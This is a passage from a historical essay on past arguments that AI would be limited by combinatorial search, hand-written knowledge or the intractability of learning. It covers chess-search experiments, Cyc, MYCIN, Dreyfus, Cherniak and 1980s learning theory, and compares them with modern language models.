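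Each extra half-move of search multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor, so a constant gain per half-move is a logarithmic return to compute. The constant gain surprised researchers, most of whom expected it to shrink with depth, as it did in checkers and Othello. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) argued that it shrinks in chess too. As Heinz summarizes the paper's explanation, chess programs err often and play unusually long games against themselves, which hides the decline. A long game gives the deeper searcher many chances to profit from a mistake, so it can keep winning about 80 percent of the points even if extra depth improves fewer and fewer of its moves. *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) likewise called the apparently linear results misleading and attributed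 them to properties of chess and of the programs.

Heinz was not convinced by that explanation. He also objected that most of the experiments had used only 16 to 80 games per match, when he calculated that detecting a decline reliably would take at least 1,000. He therefore ran 14,650 games between versions of the commercial program Fritz 6.

| Depths compared | Deeper version won | Drawn | Deeper version lost | Rating gain |
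|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain halved between the second row and the last, and Heinz concluded with 95 percent confidence that the decline was real. Returns to chess search therefore diminish in two ways, because each extra half-move takes several times as much computation as the one before and also adds fewer points. If the gains kept shrinking at the same rate, all further search would add only about 560 points in total, so returns would approach a ceiling, though this extrapolation is crude.

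The results suggest that one reason for the decline is that both players make fewer mistakes that the other can punish. As depth increased, the deeper version drew more often but did not lose more often. Chess has a perfect way to play, which no amount of search can improve on. Guid and Bratko ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that how quickly returns diminished depended on the quality of the program's evaluation function and on whether the position was balanced or lopsided.

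Self-play also leaves open how many points the same depth would gain against people. The matches against human players settled that more directly.

### How logarithmic returns passed the human champion

In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and others that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. According to the timeline in Kenneth Regan's *Chess and Informatics*, the program Cray Blitz reached a master's rating in 1981 and Belle soon followed. Hitech was a strong master by 1987. In 1988 Deep Thought, built by graduate students at Carnegie-Mellon, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament. Its successor at IBM, Deep Blue, lost a match to Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in 1997.

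Belle examined about 160,000 positions a second and Deep Blue about 200 million, roughly 1,250 times as many. By the arithmetic above, that speedup allows two extra half-moves with full search or four with ideal pruning. A master's rating in the United States starts at 2,200 and Kasparov's was about 2,800, so each of the four half-moves had to add about 150 points to close the gap. The self-play experiments had found gains of roughly that size.

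Some of Deep Blue's improvement over Belle came from a much richer evaluation function and from searching forcing lines more deeply than others, rather than from speed. Still, the comparison shows why the argument from combinatorial explosion failed in chess. Engineers increased search speed 1,250-fold, or about ten doublings, in about 14 years. Programs had to search ever more positions to gain each extra rating point, but the human champion's rating hardly changed over that time. If a program's rating rises by a steady amount with each doubling, it will eventually pass a nearly constant human rating, provided that the doublings continue and the ceiling on performance is high enough.

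Deep Blue won inefficiently. Schaeffer estimated that Kasparov examined two positions a second, so the machine needed to examine a hundred million times as many to beat him narrowly.

Even specialists misjudged how soon programs would beat human champions. In 1992 the checkers program Chinook lost a world championship match to Marion Tinsley, with two wins to his four. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* that existing brute-force techniques alone would not be enough to beat human champions at games as complex as checkers. Four years later Deep Blue won at chess, a more complex game, although it did not rely on brute force alone. In 2007 Schaeffer's team solved checkers, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

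Programmers also kept reducing the time needed to search deeper. In the forum discussion *Computer Chess Strength*, one participant estimated that an extra half-move by then added only about 50 points, but often less than doubled the search time, because programs now discard unpromising moves early. If each half-move doubles the search time, a machine 1,000 times as fast looks about ten half-moves deeper, rather than four. Unlike alpha-beta, this method sometimes discards a good move, but programs play better with it.

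### The theoretical version

The argument has a more general form in complexity theory, the study of how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Theorists call a method fast if the computation it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and NP contains those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no NP-hard problem has a fast method.

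A standard example of an NP-hard problem is 3-SAT, in which the task is to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition names three variables with a required value for each, and it holds if at least one of them has its required value. Another example is the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Planning a sequence of actions and drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence are also NP-hard in their general forms. According to the argument, if thinking consists largely of such tasks, no machine can be much better at it than people are, however fast it runs.

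Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* breaks this reasoning into premises: most of what an intelligent agent must do is NP-hard; an agent can solve such problems only when they are small; the best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals; and doing so brings only slightly greater rewards, with little effect in the long run. The futurist Ramez Naam used a version of it to argue against runaway self-improvement. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but thinks that nearly every premise is doubtful or false.

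The first premise depends on worst-case results. If P and NP differ, any method that always solves an NP-hard problem correctly must be slow on some sufficiently large instances, but typical instances may still be easy. Engineers routinely use programs that solve 3-SAT and similar problems to check software and prove theorems, sometimes with millions of variables and conditions, and Gwern cites an exact solution to a traveling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. In 1981 theorists proved that chess generalized to boards of any size requires exponential time, whether or not P equals NP. That proof concerns what happens as the board grows without limit, so it doesn't rule out strong play on the standard 64-square board, where a computer beat Kasparov.

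A good approximation is also often enough. By 2007, Gwern reports, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would gain almost nothing from closing that gap, which could take an enormous amount of computing. For some NP-hard problems, theorists have shown that even getting close to the best answer is NP-hard. But this too is a worst-case result, and a planner can often change the problem. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse owner who marks the floor so that robots always know where they are.

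Brains are physical devices with limited time and energy, so they presumably face the same limits. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would plausibly constrain human brains just as much as electronic computers. Aaronson argues that machines could outdo people with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us, without fast solutions to every NP problem. This seems to rule out using NP-hardness to argue for a cap at or below human level, because people reach that level without solving NP-hard problems quickly. It does not establish how far above human level a machine could go.

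### Learned judgment

Human chess masters examine perhaps a hundred branches before a move because they can tell at a glance which ones deserve attention. Lighthill thought a program could get such judgment only from people, and reported that nobody at the time thought programs that learn could be applied to chess.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. DeepMind gave the program the rules of chess and no human games or advice. For each position, a neural network predicted who would win and gave every legal move a probability as an estimate of how promising it was. The search followed the promising moves further and mostly ignored the rest. After each game, training adjusted the network so that its probabilities moved toward the moves the search had preferred and its prediction moved toward the actual result. The better network then guided a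 better search, which supplied better training examples.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs, which examined about 60 million. Its learned judgment made up for searching 1,000 times more slowly. AlphaZero needed some 44 million practice games to acquire that judgment, but the training happens once and improves every later search.

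A small experiment from July 2026 measured the effects of learned judgment and search separately. Alsakka (2026) trained a chess network with only 3.45 million parameters and tested it against Stockfish at various strengths. Without search, the network rated 2,448, the level of a strong master. Adding a search of 800 simulated continuations raised its rating to 2,734. Beyond that, the returns to search were still logarithmic, with each doubling adding about 55 points, up to a rating of 2,967 at 12,800 simulations. The gains showed no sign of leveling off.

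Theorem proving, which Lighthill used as an example, has followed the same pattern. If each step of a proof offered only ten choices, there would be 10^1000 possible sequences of 1,000 steps, too many for any computer to enumerate. Yet *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes Anthropic's AI-produced proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, and both proofs come with versions that software can check line by line. Systems that find such proofs must be choosing well among the possible steps, because they could have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

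### What remains of the argument

P versus NP is still open. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* described it as unsolved on November 28, 2026, and it remained so when Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered the VP versus VNP proofs on December 3. Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96 percent after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow at some fixed exponential rate. Its refutation means that for any exponential rate, however slow, some method solves 3-SAT faster. This need not make large problems practical, because running time can grow more slowly than every exponential and still exceed the capacity of any computer. But it does show that experts can be wrong about where exponential growth is unavoidable.

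Some problems seem to have no shortcut, and ciphers are built from them. A 128-bit key has about 3.4×10^38 possible values. If every arithmetic operation in Grok 4's training had tested one key, the run would have covered about one key in 700 billion. Greater intelligence would not help unless it found a flaw in the cipher, so an intelligent attacker would look for a way around it. Gwern notes that American intelligence agencies have obtained secrets by stealing keys, tampering with hardware in the mail and tapping cables.

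Lighthill and Schwartz were right that search without judgment becomes infeasible as problems grow. No foreseeable increase in speed would let a program run a company or cure a disease by trying every sequence of actions, and such tasks, unlike chess, have no exact rules for working out what each action leads to. These limits apply to search without judgment. A program with better judgment needs less search, and the mathematics of search trees doesn't restrict how good its judgment can become. In 1986, however, people had to write nearly all the judgment in AI programs by hand.

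## Knowledge and why faster machines seemed beside the point

In December 1987 McCarthy replied to Schwartz in *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, using a distinction from a paper he had written with Patrick Hayes. A program has a heuristic problem if it can describe the possible answers but takes too long to find a good one. It has an epistemological problem if it cannot describe the relevant facts. Schwartz had blamed the combinatorial explosion, which is a heuristic problem, but McCarthy replied that the main difficulty was "epistemology not heuristics". Nobody could yet characterize the information that a person gets and uses in an ordinary situation, so nobody could give it to a computer. A faster machine, like a faster R1, would only reach the same answers sooner.

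Even when researchers knew how to express a fact, somebody still had to extract it from an expert and type it in. This work was known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and how fast it went depended on human labor rather than processor speed.

### What MYCIN could not describe

McCarthy liked to make the point with MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) explains that MYCIN asked about symptoms, suspected sites of infection and laboratory results, accepted only single words or stock phrases, and then recommended antibiotics. Its rules had the same if-then form as R1's. One well-known rule, in plain English, was that if the infection is in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is some evidence that they are *Bacteroides*.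 MYCIN recorded each conclusion, and other rules could use it.

Builders extended such programs the way McDermott had extended R1, by having experts correct the programs' mistakes. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) wrote in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for a program to match an ordinary practitioner in many useful tasks, and that about as many again would take it most of the way to the level of the best experts. On its own task, MYCIN scored higher than practicing physicians and about as high as specialists.

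But if a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of fluid loss long before then. MYCIN had terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It could not represent two things happening at once, such as a drug working while a patient weakens. It also never compared one patient with another, so modifying it to learn from its cases would have been difficult.

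Adding rules would not obviously have helped. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, McCarthy gave the example that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this one fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain a noise or a silence. A rule ties the fact to a single procedure, so a programmer would have to foresee every use and write a separate rule for each. McCarthy (1987), commenting on a draft of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper, asked whether anyone could teach MYCIN about time by adding rules or would have to rewrite it from scratch. He guessed that it needed a new foundation but could keep its old rules more or less intact.

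Lenat and Feigenbaum agreed that such programs were brittle. An expert system performed well within its subject but failed abruptly outside it. People also do worse outside their subject, but their performance declines more gradually because they can fall back on more general knowledge. A skin-disease program given data about a ten-year-old car with reddish spots might conclude that the car had measles. If somebody accidentally drilled a hole through the base of a milling machine, a factory worker would realize that the machine could still cut large parts but that small ones might drop through. A scheduling program could not work that out unless its builders had thought of holes.

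Builders cannot solve this by listing everything relevant, because everyday problems have no fixed set of relevant facts. McCarthy, in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, described a physics exam that asked students to find the height of a building with a barometer. The expected answer was to compare the air pressure at the top and bottom. A student could also drop the barometer and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height. An examiner can judge all of these answers, but nobody could have listed beforehand the facts needed to do so.

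### Knowledge in place of speed

The best numerical evidence that knowledge mattered most came from Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. Feigenbaum and others began it at Stanford in the 1960s. Lenat and Feigenbaum reported how many candidate structures remained for the formula C20H43N as the program was given more knowledge of chemistry.

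| Knowledge added | Structures left to consider |
|---|---|
| Geometry alone | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemical principles | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

A blind search would have to run about 43 million times as fast to gain as much from speed alone. Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that somebody might build a machine with 43 million processors by 1995, but that researchers could have asked a chemist in 1965.

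They allowed that a large enough increase in speed might suffice where the target is fixed, as in beating every human at chess. But Lenat's experience had convinced him that such cases were unusual. He had expected processor time to limit his program Eurisko, which tried to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. After running it for several thousand hours of processor time, he found that the limit was instead its lack of the general knowledge that people take for granted. The two men were equally doubtful about the neural networks then coming back into fashion. Their list of wishes that don't come true included "If only our neural net were big enough".

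### The arithmetic of writing down common sense

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to supply the missing knowledge by hand, at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), the American response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to go through a one-volume desk encyclopedia and enter both what each article said and what its writer assumed the reader already knew.

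Their first article was three sentences about coke, the fuel. Its unstated assumptions included that half a piece of coke is still a piece of coke and that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the ingredients. Lenat (1995) later gave simpler examples, such as that you must be awake to eat and that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. Textbooks and encyclopedias rarely state such things, because readers would find them confusing or insulting.

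The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues assumed that one person could enter a paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, entering them all would take 150 person-years. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had nine times as many articles, each about five times as long, so entering it at the same rate would have taken 6,750 person-years.

Common sense had to be entered as well, and in late 1985 every new article still required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would drop to one entry for every ten articles. At two dozen entries an article, the whole encyclopedia would need 720,000, while at the hoped-for rate it would need 3,000. If the rate didn't fall, they wrote, they might have to find new ways of organizing the knowledge to keep it from growing unmanageably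 large.

By 1987 the target was just under a million frames, each an entry listing the properties of one concept. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought this was about all that a person knows. They multiplied 30,000 articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000. Marvin Minsky had reached a similar figure, 800,000, by assuming that a person forms four lasting memories an hour over the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum budgeted 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Each worker would have to enter 25 frames a working day, about one every 20 minutes, and each frame would cost $50. A computer a thousand times as fast would barely have shortened this schedule.

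### The threshold at which learning was to take over

Lenat and Feigenbaum intended manual knowledge entry to be temporary. They thought learning speeds up as knowledge grows, because a learner understands new things by relating them to familiar ones. Programs that started with little knowledge therefore learned little and soon ran out of discoveries. Lenat's solution was to have people enter enough knowledge by hand for learning to sustain itself.

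He and Feigenbaum described three stages. People would first enter a broad base of knowledge into a program. The program would then know enough to learn faster by reading than from its human teachers. Once it had absorbed what people knew, it would have to do its own research to learn more. They expected the first two stages to take about a decade each and to produce a system with human breadth and depth of knowledge. They were predicting increasing returns, in which each new fact makes the next one easier to learn. They were less sure of this prediction than of the importance of knowledge, and called the evidence that anyone could carry out the plan before 2000 only "suggestive".

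Entering the knowledge took far longer than a decade, but it did get done. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and grew to some 30 million assertions. An assertion is smaller than a frame, but if 30 assertions make a frame, Cyc reached the million frames its founders had asked for. Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon begin to learn mainly by itself, but it never did.

Outsiders had few chances to measure what Cyc could do. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, questioned it in a short session in 1994 and told Stanford Magazine that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed. In 2016, 31 years into the work, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's makers thought it ready for commercial use. Its publicly known uses needed only ordinary expert-system and database-integration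 methods. Nobody published results for Cyc on the standard public tests, so it is hard to tell whether returns to added knowledge shrank steadily or were small all along. At the least, a million frames' worth of hand-written knowledge was not enough to start the acceleration.

### Dreyfus: everyday skill does not consist of rules

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked AI in 1965, thought projects like Cyc were hopeless. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and later with his brother Stuart in *Mind over Machine* (1986), he argued that most human know-how is not a collection of facts and rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed his instructor gave him. An experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the feel of the road. According to Dreyfus, he can't state a rule for this because he no longer follows one. When an engineer asks an expert for rules, the expert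 gives the ones he learned as a beginner, and a program built from them performs worse than he does.

The brothers supported this with a small experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. The adding took up almost all his capacity for deliberate calculation, yet he still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong play depends heavily on recognition, though the experiment tested only one player, and fast recognition could itself result from many unconscious rules.

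Dreyfus also had a logical argument. To apply a rule, you must judge whether it covers the present situation. If that judgment requires another rule, the second rule needs a third, and so on. At some point a person must simply see what the situation calls for. Cherniak's *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* summarizes a related point by Dreyfus, that common sense is dense like the number line, with always another area between any two. If so, the number of new entries per article would never have settled down as Lenat hoped.

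MYCIN is a counterexample to the strongest version of this view, because it matched specialists at a narrow task with a few hundred rules. Experts' inability to state their rules is also weak evidence by itself, since people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. Dreyfus's argument was stronger for unrestricted everyday situations, for which nobody ever wrote a satisfactory set of rules.

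He and his brother applied this objection only to some kinds of machine. In the 1988 *Daedalus* issue on AI, they welcomed neural networks, which could learn from examples without anyone stating rules. But they doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body.

### Cherniak: a program nobody could check

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak raised a different difficulty in 1988. He asked how large the program would be if somebody did write down the whole contents of a mind, and how anyone would know that it was right.

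Cherniak estimated the size by adding up what a well-read adult might know. He allowed 100,000 words and concepts, 100,000 facts, 100,000 goals, and 600,000 patterns for perceiving things and moving about. A person who lives 70 years, sleeps for a third of them, and keeps one memory from every ten waking minutes would also have over two million memories of events, which make up most of the total of about three million elements. As a check, he calculated that even ten million elements would fit in the brain, with roughly a million connections available for each.

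Studies of the time found that finished software contained about one error for every 100 statements, and that corrections were more likely to contain errors than the original code. If a mind has ten million elements of 100 statements each, as Cherniak supposed at one point, its program would have a billion statements and around ten million errors. Engineers could not remove these errors by mathematical proof, because they had managed such proofs only for programs of under 500 lines. They could not test every case either. If a computer had run since the Big Bang, checking one combination of truth values in the time light takes to cross a proton, it still could not have finished checking whether 138 independent statements were consistent.

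The remaining option is to test the program on a sample, as engineers do with other machines. But a fair sample has to reflect the situations that will matter in use, and for a general intelligence these depend on the whole range of human purposes, which nobody can define exactly. Cherniak concluded that a program of the human mind might exist and work without anyone being able to establish that it was correct. He thought it might therefore have to remain a laboratory curiosity, and asked whether people could reasonably rely on it as much as on a human taxi driver. He expected neural networks to make the difficulty worse.

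This argument is about trust and does not limit how capable a program could be. Cherniak said he had not proved such a program impossible to build, and he left open the possibility that a simpler program unlike the human mind might match human intelligence.

He also estimated that the genes that specify the brain would fill 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages, far less than the program of a grown mind would. Most of what an adult knows must therefore come from experience, which suggested an alternative to writing minds by hand. Trained networks are similar in that a fairly short program sets billions of parameters.

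### After networks learned from text

Language models bypassed the entry bottleneck because they learn from text without anyone entering it by hand or spelling out what its writers left unsaid. GPT-3's 300 billion pieces of training text would make about three billion paragraphs of 100 pieces each. At Cyc's planned rate of one paragraph per person per day, entering them would have taken about 15 million person-years. Few writers state that glass breaks, though many sentences depend on it. A model that must predict how "He dropped the glass on the stone floor, and it" continues does better if its parameters reflect that fact.

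Faster machines did little for programs whose knowledge people wrote by hand, so McCarthy was right about the programs he criticized. But speed mattered in a way that he and Schwartz had not debated, because it made another way of acquiring knowledge practical.

McCarthy had also come close to describing what a learning program would need. In the discussion after his 1984 lecture, printed in *Common Sense Reasoning*, someone asked whether a program would need 20 years of experience to acquire common sense. McCarthy answered that early learning programs could only tune a set of numbers, and that Arthur Samuel's checkers program could not play in some ways however its numbers were set. A program able to learn would need a form in which a small change in behavior was a small change in the representation. He said existing ways of changing programs amounted to "education by brain surgery". Large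 neural networks also learn only by tuning numbers, but they have billions of them, so they can produce far more kinds of behavior, and training can move toward a given behavior in small steps.

Lenat and Feigenbaum were wrong that a machine needed a large hand-built store of knowledge before it could learn by reading, since a language model starts with random parameters and learns from text. They were right that competence takes an immense amount of specific knowledge, and partly right that knowledge speeds up learning. A trained language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples, which an untrained network cannot do.

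The case for Dreyfus is also mixed. The systems that finally handled everyday language contain no list of rules about the world, and researchers did not build them by extending Cyc. Yet these systems run on ordinary digital computers, which he had thought were the wrong kind of machine, and they learned much of common sense from text, without a body or human needs.

A few years ago, people still disputed how much common sense the models had learned. Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that Lenat's goal of getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". Later results suggest that models have at least some. *Global PIQA* (2025) tests practical knowledge of the physical world in more than 100 languages. Each question describes a situation and offers two continuations, only one of which makes sense. The questions were written by hand by 335 researchers from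 65 countries, and many are about local foods and customs. Google reported in November 2025 that its model Gemini 3 Pro answered about 93 percent correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. Accuracy was lower in languages with little written text, by as much as 37 points, as one would expect if models get their common sense from reading. Choosing between two answers is easier than noticing unprompted that a cholera patient needs fluids, so models that score well may still sometimes fail as MYCIN did.

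Cherniak's worry has held up best. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic a language model performs, but nobody can read its billions of parameters and determine how it will behave in every situation. Researchers have traced how some models carry out particular small tasks, but they are far from being able to check a whole model. Companies mostly test samples of behavior, as Cherniak expected, and they struggle with the problem he described of choosing samples that represent real use. He was too pessimistic in thinking this might keep such programs in the laboratory. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, although nobody has proved their software correct. The evidence for their safety is their crash record over millions of miles. In a footnote, Cherniak described AI engineering as pulling ahead of theory, with "diminishing understanding of how and where the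 software works", a trend he had already mocked in a short story.

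## Learning and the early proofs that it is intractable

If a program could learn from examples, nobody would need to write out its rules. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how to change each parameter in a many-layered network to reduce its error. Within three years researchers had trained small networks to pronounce English text, predict features of protein structure and play backgammon. Over the same period, others measured how fast training times grew with task size, and theorists proved that learning could require impossible amounts of computing or impossible numbers of examples.

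### Small successes and the 1988 epilogue

Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on simple neural networks, in 1988. In his essay *One AI or Many?* (1988, available on The Daily Papert), Papert conceded that the book had shown serious limits only for networks with a single layer of adjustable parameters.

In a new epilogue, Minsky and Papert raised the problem of scale. One of the revival's showpieces was a network that learned to tell whether a row of six on-off inputs was symmetrical. It needed 1,208 passes through all 64 possible rows, or 77,312 presentations. Minsky and Papert wondered whether the training time grew exponentially with the length of the row. They wrote that if a row of 100 inputs took something like 2^200 presentations, most observers would lose interest.

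In *ONR Final Report 1988*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research, Minsky (1988) gave two more reasons to expect trouble. Gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps, can get stuck where every small change makes things worse even though much better settings exist elsewhere. He also expected that if a single network learned several kinds of task, the tasks would interfere with each other more as the network grew. He acknowledged that enthusiasts would disagree and that the question could not yet be settled.

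In *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, Tesauro and Janssens (1988) measured the growth directly. Their task was parity, in which the network must output 1 if an odd number of its inputs are on and 0 otherwise. They gave each network twice as many hidden units (the units between input and output) as inputs, tuned the training settings for each size as far as was practical, and trained until the network got every pattern right.

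| Inputs | Presentations needed | Passes through all patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 24 |
| 3 | 265 | 33 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 75 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 130 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 310 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 800 |
| 8 | 500,000 | 2,000 |

Each extra input multiplied the number of presentations needed by about four, so several weeks on a workstation were enough for at most eight inputs. If the trend is 5 × 4^n presentations for n inputs, all the compute that xAI used for Grok 4 would be enough for about 36 inputs. Quickprop, a better training rule from the same period, cut the passes for eight inputs from about 2,000 to 172, but the number of passes still almost doubled with each added input.

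Tesauro and Janssens warned that seven small cases were a weak basis for extrapolation and that requiring perfect performance might have made the growth worse, but they still concluded that learning such functions was "effectively intractable". In a companion study of 32-input parity, *Scaling Relationships in Back-Propagation Learning*, Tesauro found that the time needed even to memorize a fixed list of patterns grew toward infinity as the list approached a critical length.

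Parity is about as hard as a task can be for this kind of learner. Knowing all the inputs but one gives no information about the answer, so a network's error doesn't fall when it is only partly correct. Most things people want to learn are easier because part of the input does give information about the answer. For example, a few strokes of a handwritten 7 already make it unlikely to be an 8.

### Finding the parameters is NP-complete

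Stephen Judd proved in 1987 that training a neural network is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and a proposed solution can be checked quickly. The problem is to decide whether any setting of a given network's parameters gets every example in a given list right. It stays NP-complete even if the network has to get only two-thirds of the examples right. Judd's proof used large, irregular networks, so simple ones might still be easy to train.

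In 1988, Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* showed that training can be intractable even for a network of three units. The network has n binary inputs, two hidden units that receive all the inputs, and one output unit that receives only the outputs of the hidden units. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether its weighted sum passes a threshold. Deciding whether such a network can fit a given list of examples is NP-complete, even when the number of examples is only proportional to n.

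The proof turns a known NP-complete puzzle into a training problem. The puzzle gives some people and a list of groups they belong to, and asks whether the people can be split between two rooms so that no group is wholly in one room. Blum and Rivest give each person an input and write three kinds of example:

1. With every input off, the right answer is "yes".
2. With exactly one person's input on, the right answer is "no".
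3. With the inputs of all of one group's members on, the right answer is "yes".

Between them, the two hidden units must reject every individual person but no group. If one unit rejected every member of a group, it would also have to reject the group, because the group's weighted sum is the total of its members' sums. So putting the people the first unit rejects in one room and everyone else in the other solves the puzzle. A few extra examples prevent the network from fitting the list in any other way. A fast training method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

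More recent work suggests that the worst case is even harder. Abrahamsen's *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* showed that training networks to within a given error is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Theorists expect this problem to be harder than anything in NP.

Blum and Rivest pointed out that a different network might make the same examples easy to learn, and one of their own results illustrates this. Training is also NP-complete for a variant they considered, in which the output indicates whether the two hidden units disagree. But a single unit that also receives the product of every pair of inputs can fit any examples that the variant can, and a standard method finds its parameters quickly. Training is easier here because the model is larger than the task strictly requires. For 100 inputs, it has about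 5,000 parameters instead of about 200.

### How many examples a network needs

A network that fits its examples may still be wrong about new cases. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave what became the standard definition of successful learning. An unknown source produces random examples, and an unknown rule from a given class labels them. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. It must do so for every source and every rule in the class, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. Valiant found that some useful classes of rules are learnable in this sense, although computational complexity seemed to set serious limits.

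A counting argument gives a rough estimate of the sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has a probability below e^(−εm) of getting all m random examples right. A network with W parameters of b bits each can express at most 2^(bW) rules. The chance that at least one bad rule fits all the examples is therefore below 2^(bW) × e^(−εm), which becomes tiny once m is well above 0.7 × bW/ε. By this estimate, the number of examples needed is proportional to the number of parameters and inversely proportional to the tolerated error.

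Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, proved a sample-size bound for networks with N threshold units and W real-valued parameters. If a network is trained on at least (32W/ε) × ln(32N/ε) examples and gets all but a fraction ε/2 of them right, it will almost certainly be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new ones. They also proved that, for fully connected networks with one hidden layer, any learning method given fewer than roughly W/ε examples will sometimes fail on some sources of examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they suggested W/ε examples as a rule of thumb, or ten per parameter for 90 percent accuracy, and said that it seemed to work fairly well in practice.

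In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network with 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It misread about 5 percent of new digits. The rule of thumb gives 9,760 / 0.05, or about 195,000, as the number of examples needed for that accuracy, and the full formula gives more than 80 million. LeCun's group had 7,291. This does not contradict the theorem, whose converse implies only that a learner with so few examples would fail on some source of examples, and handwritten digits were evidently an easier source.

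Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Under the rule of thumb, a network that size needs 10 trillion examples to reach 90 percent accuracy and 100 trillion to reach 99 percent. A person labeling one example a second would take over 300,000 years to produce the 10 trillion, so in 1989 the figure would have looked like proof that nobody could ever train such a network. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion pieces of text, which nobody had to label because the right answers are in the text itself. The comparison is loose, since neighboring pieces of text are not independent and predicting text is not a yes-or-no task. Still, a rich enough company can sometimes meet a data requirement that grows in proportion to the size of the network.

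### Learning and code-breaking

The NP-completeness proofs applied to particular networks, so a learner could avoid them by using something else. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant gave intractability results for some tasks that apply to any learner that works in a reasonable time, however it stores what it has learned.

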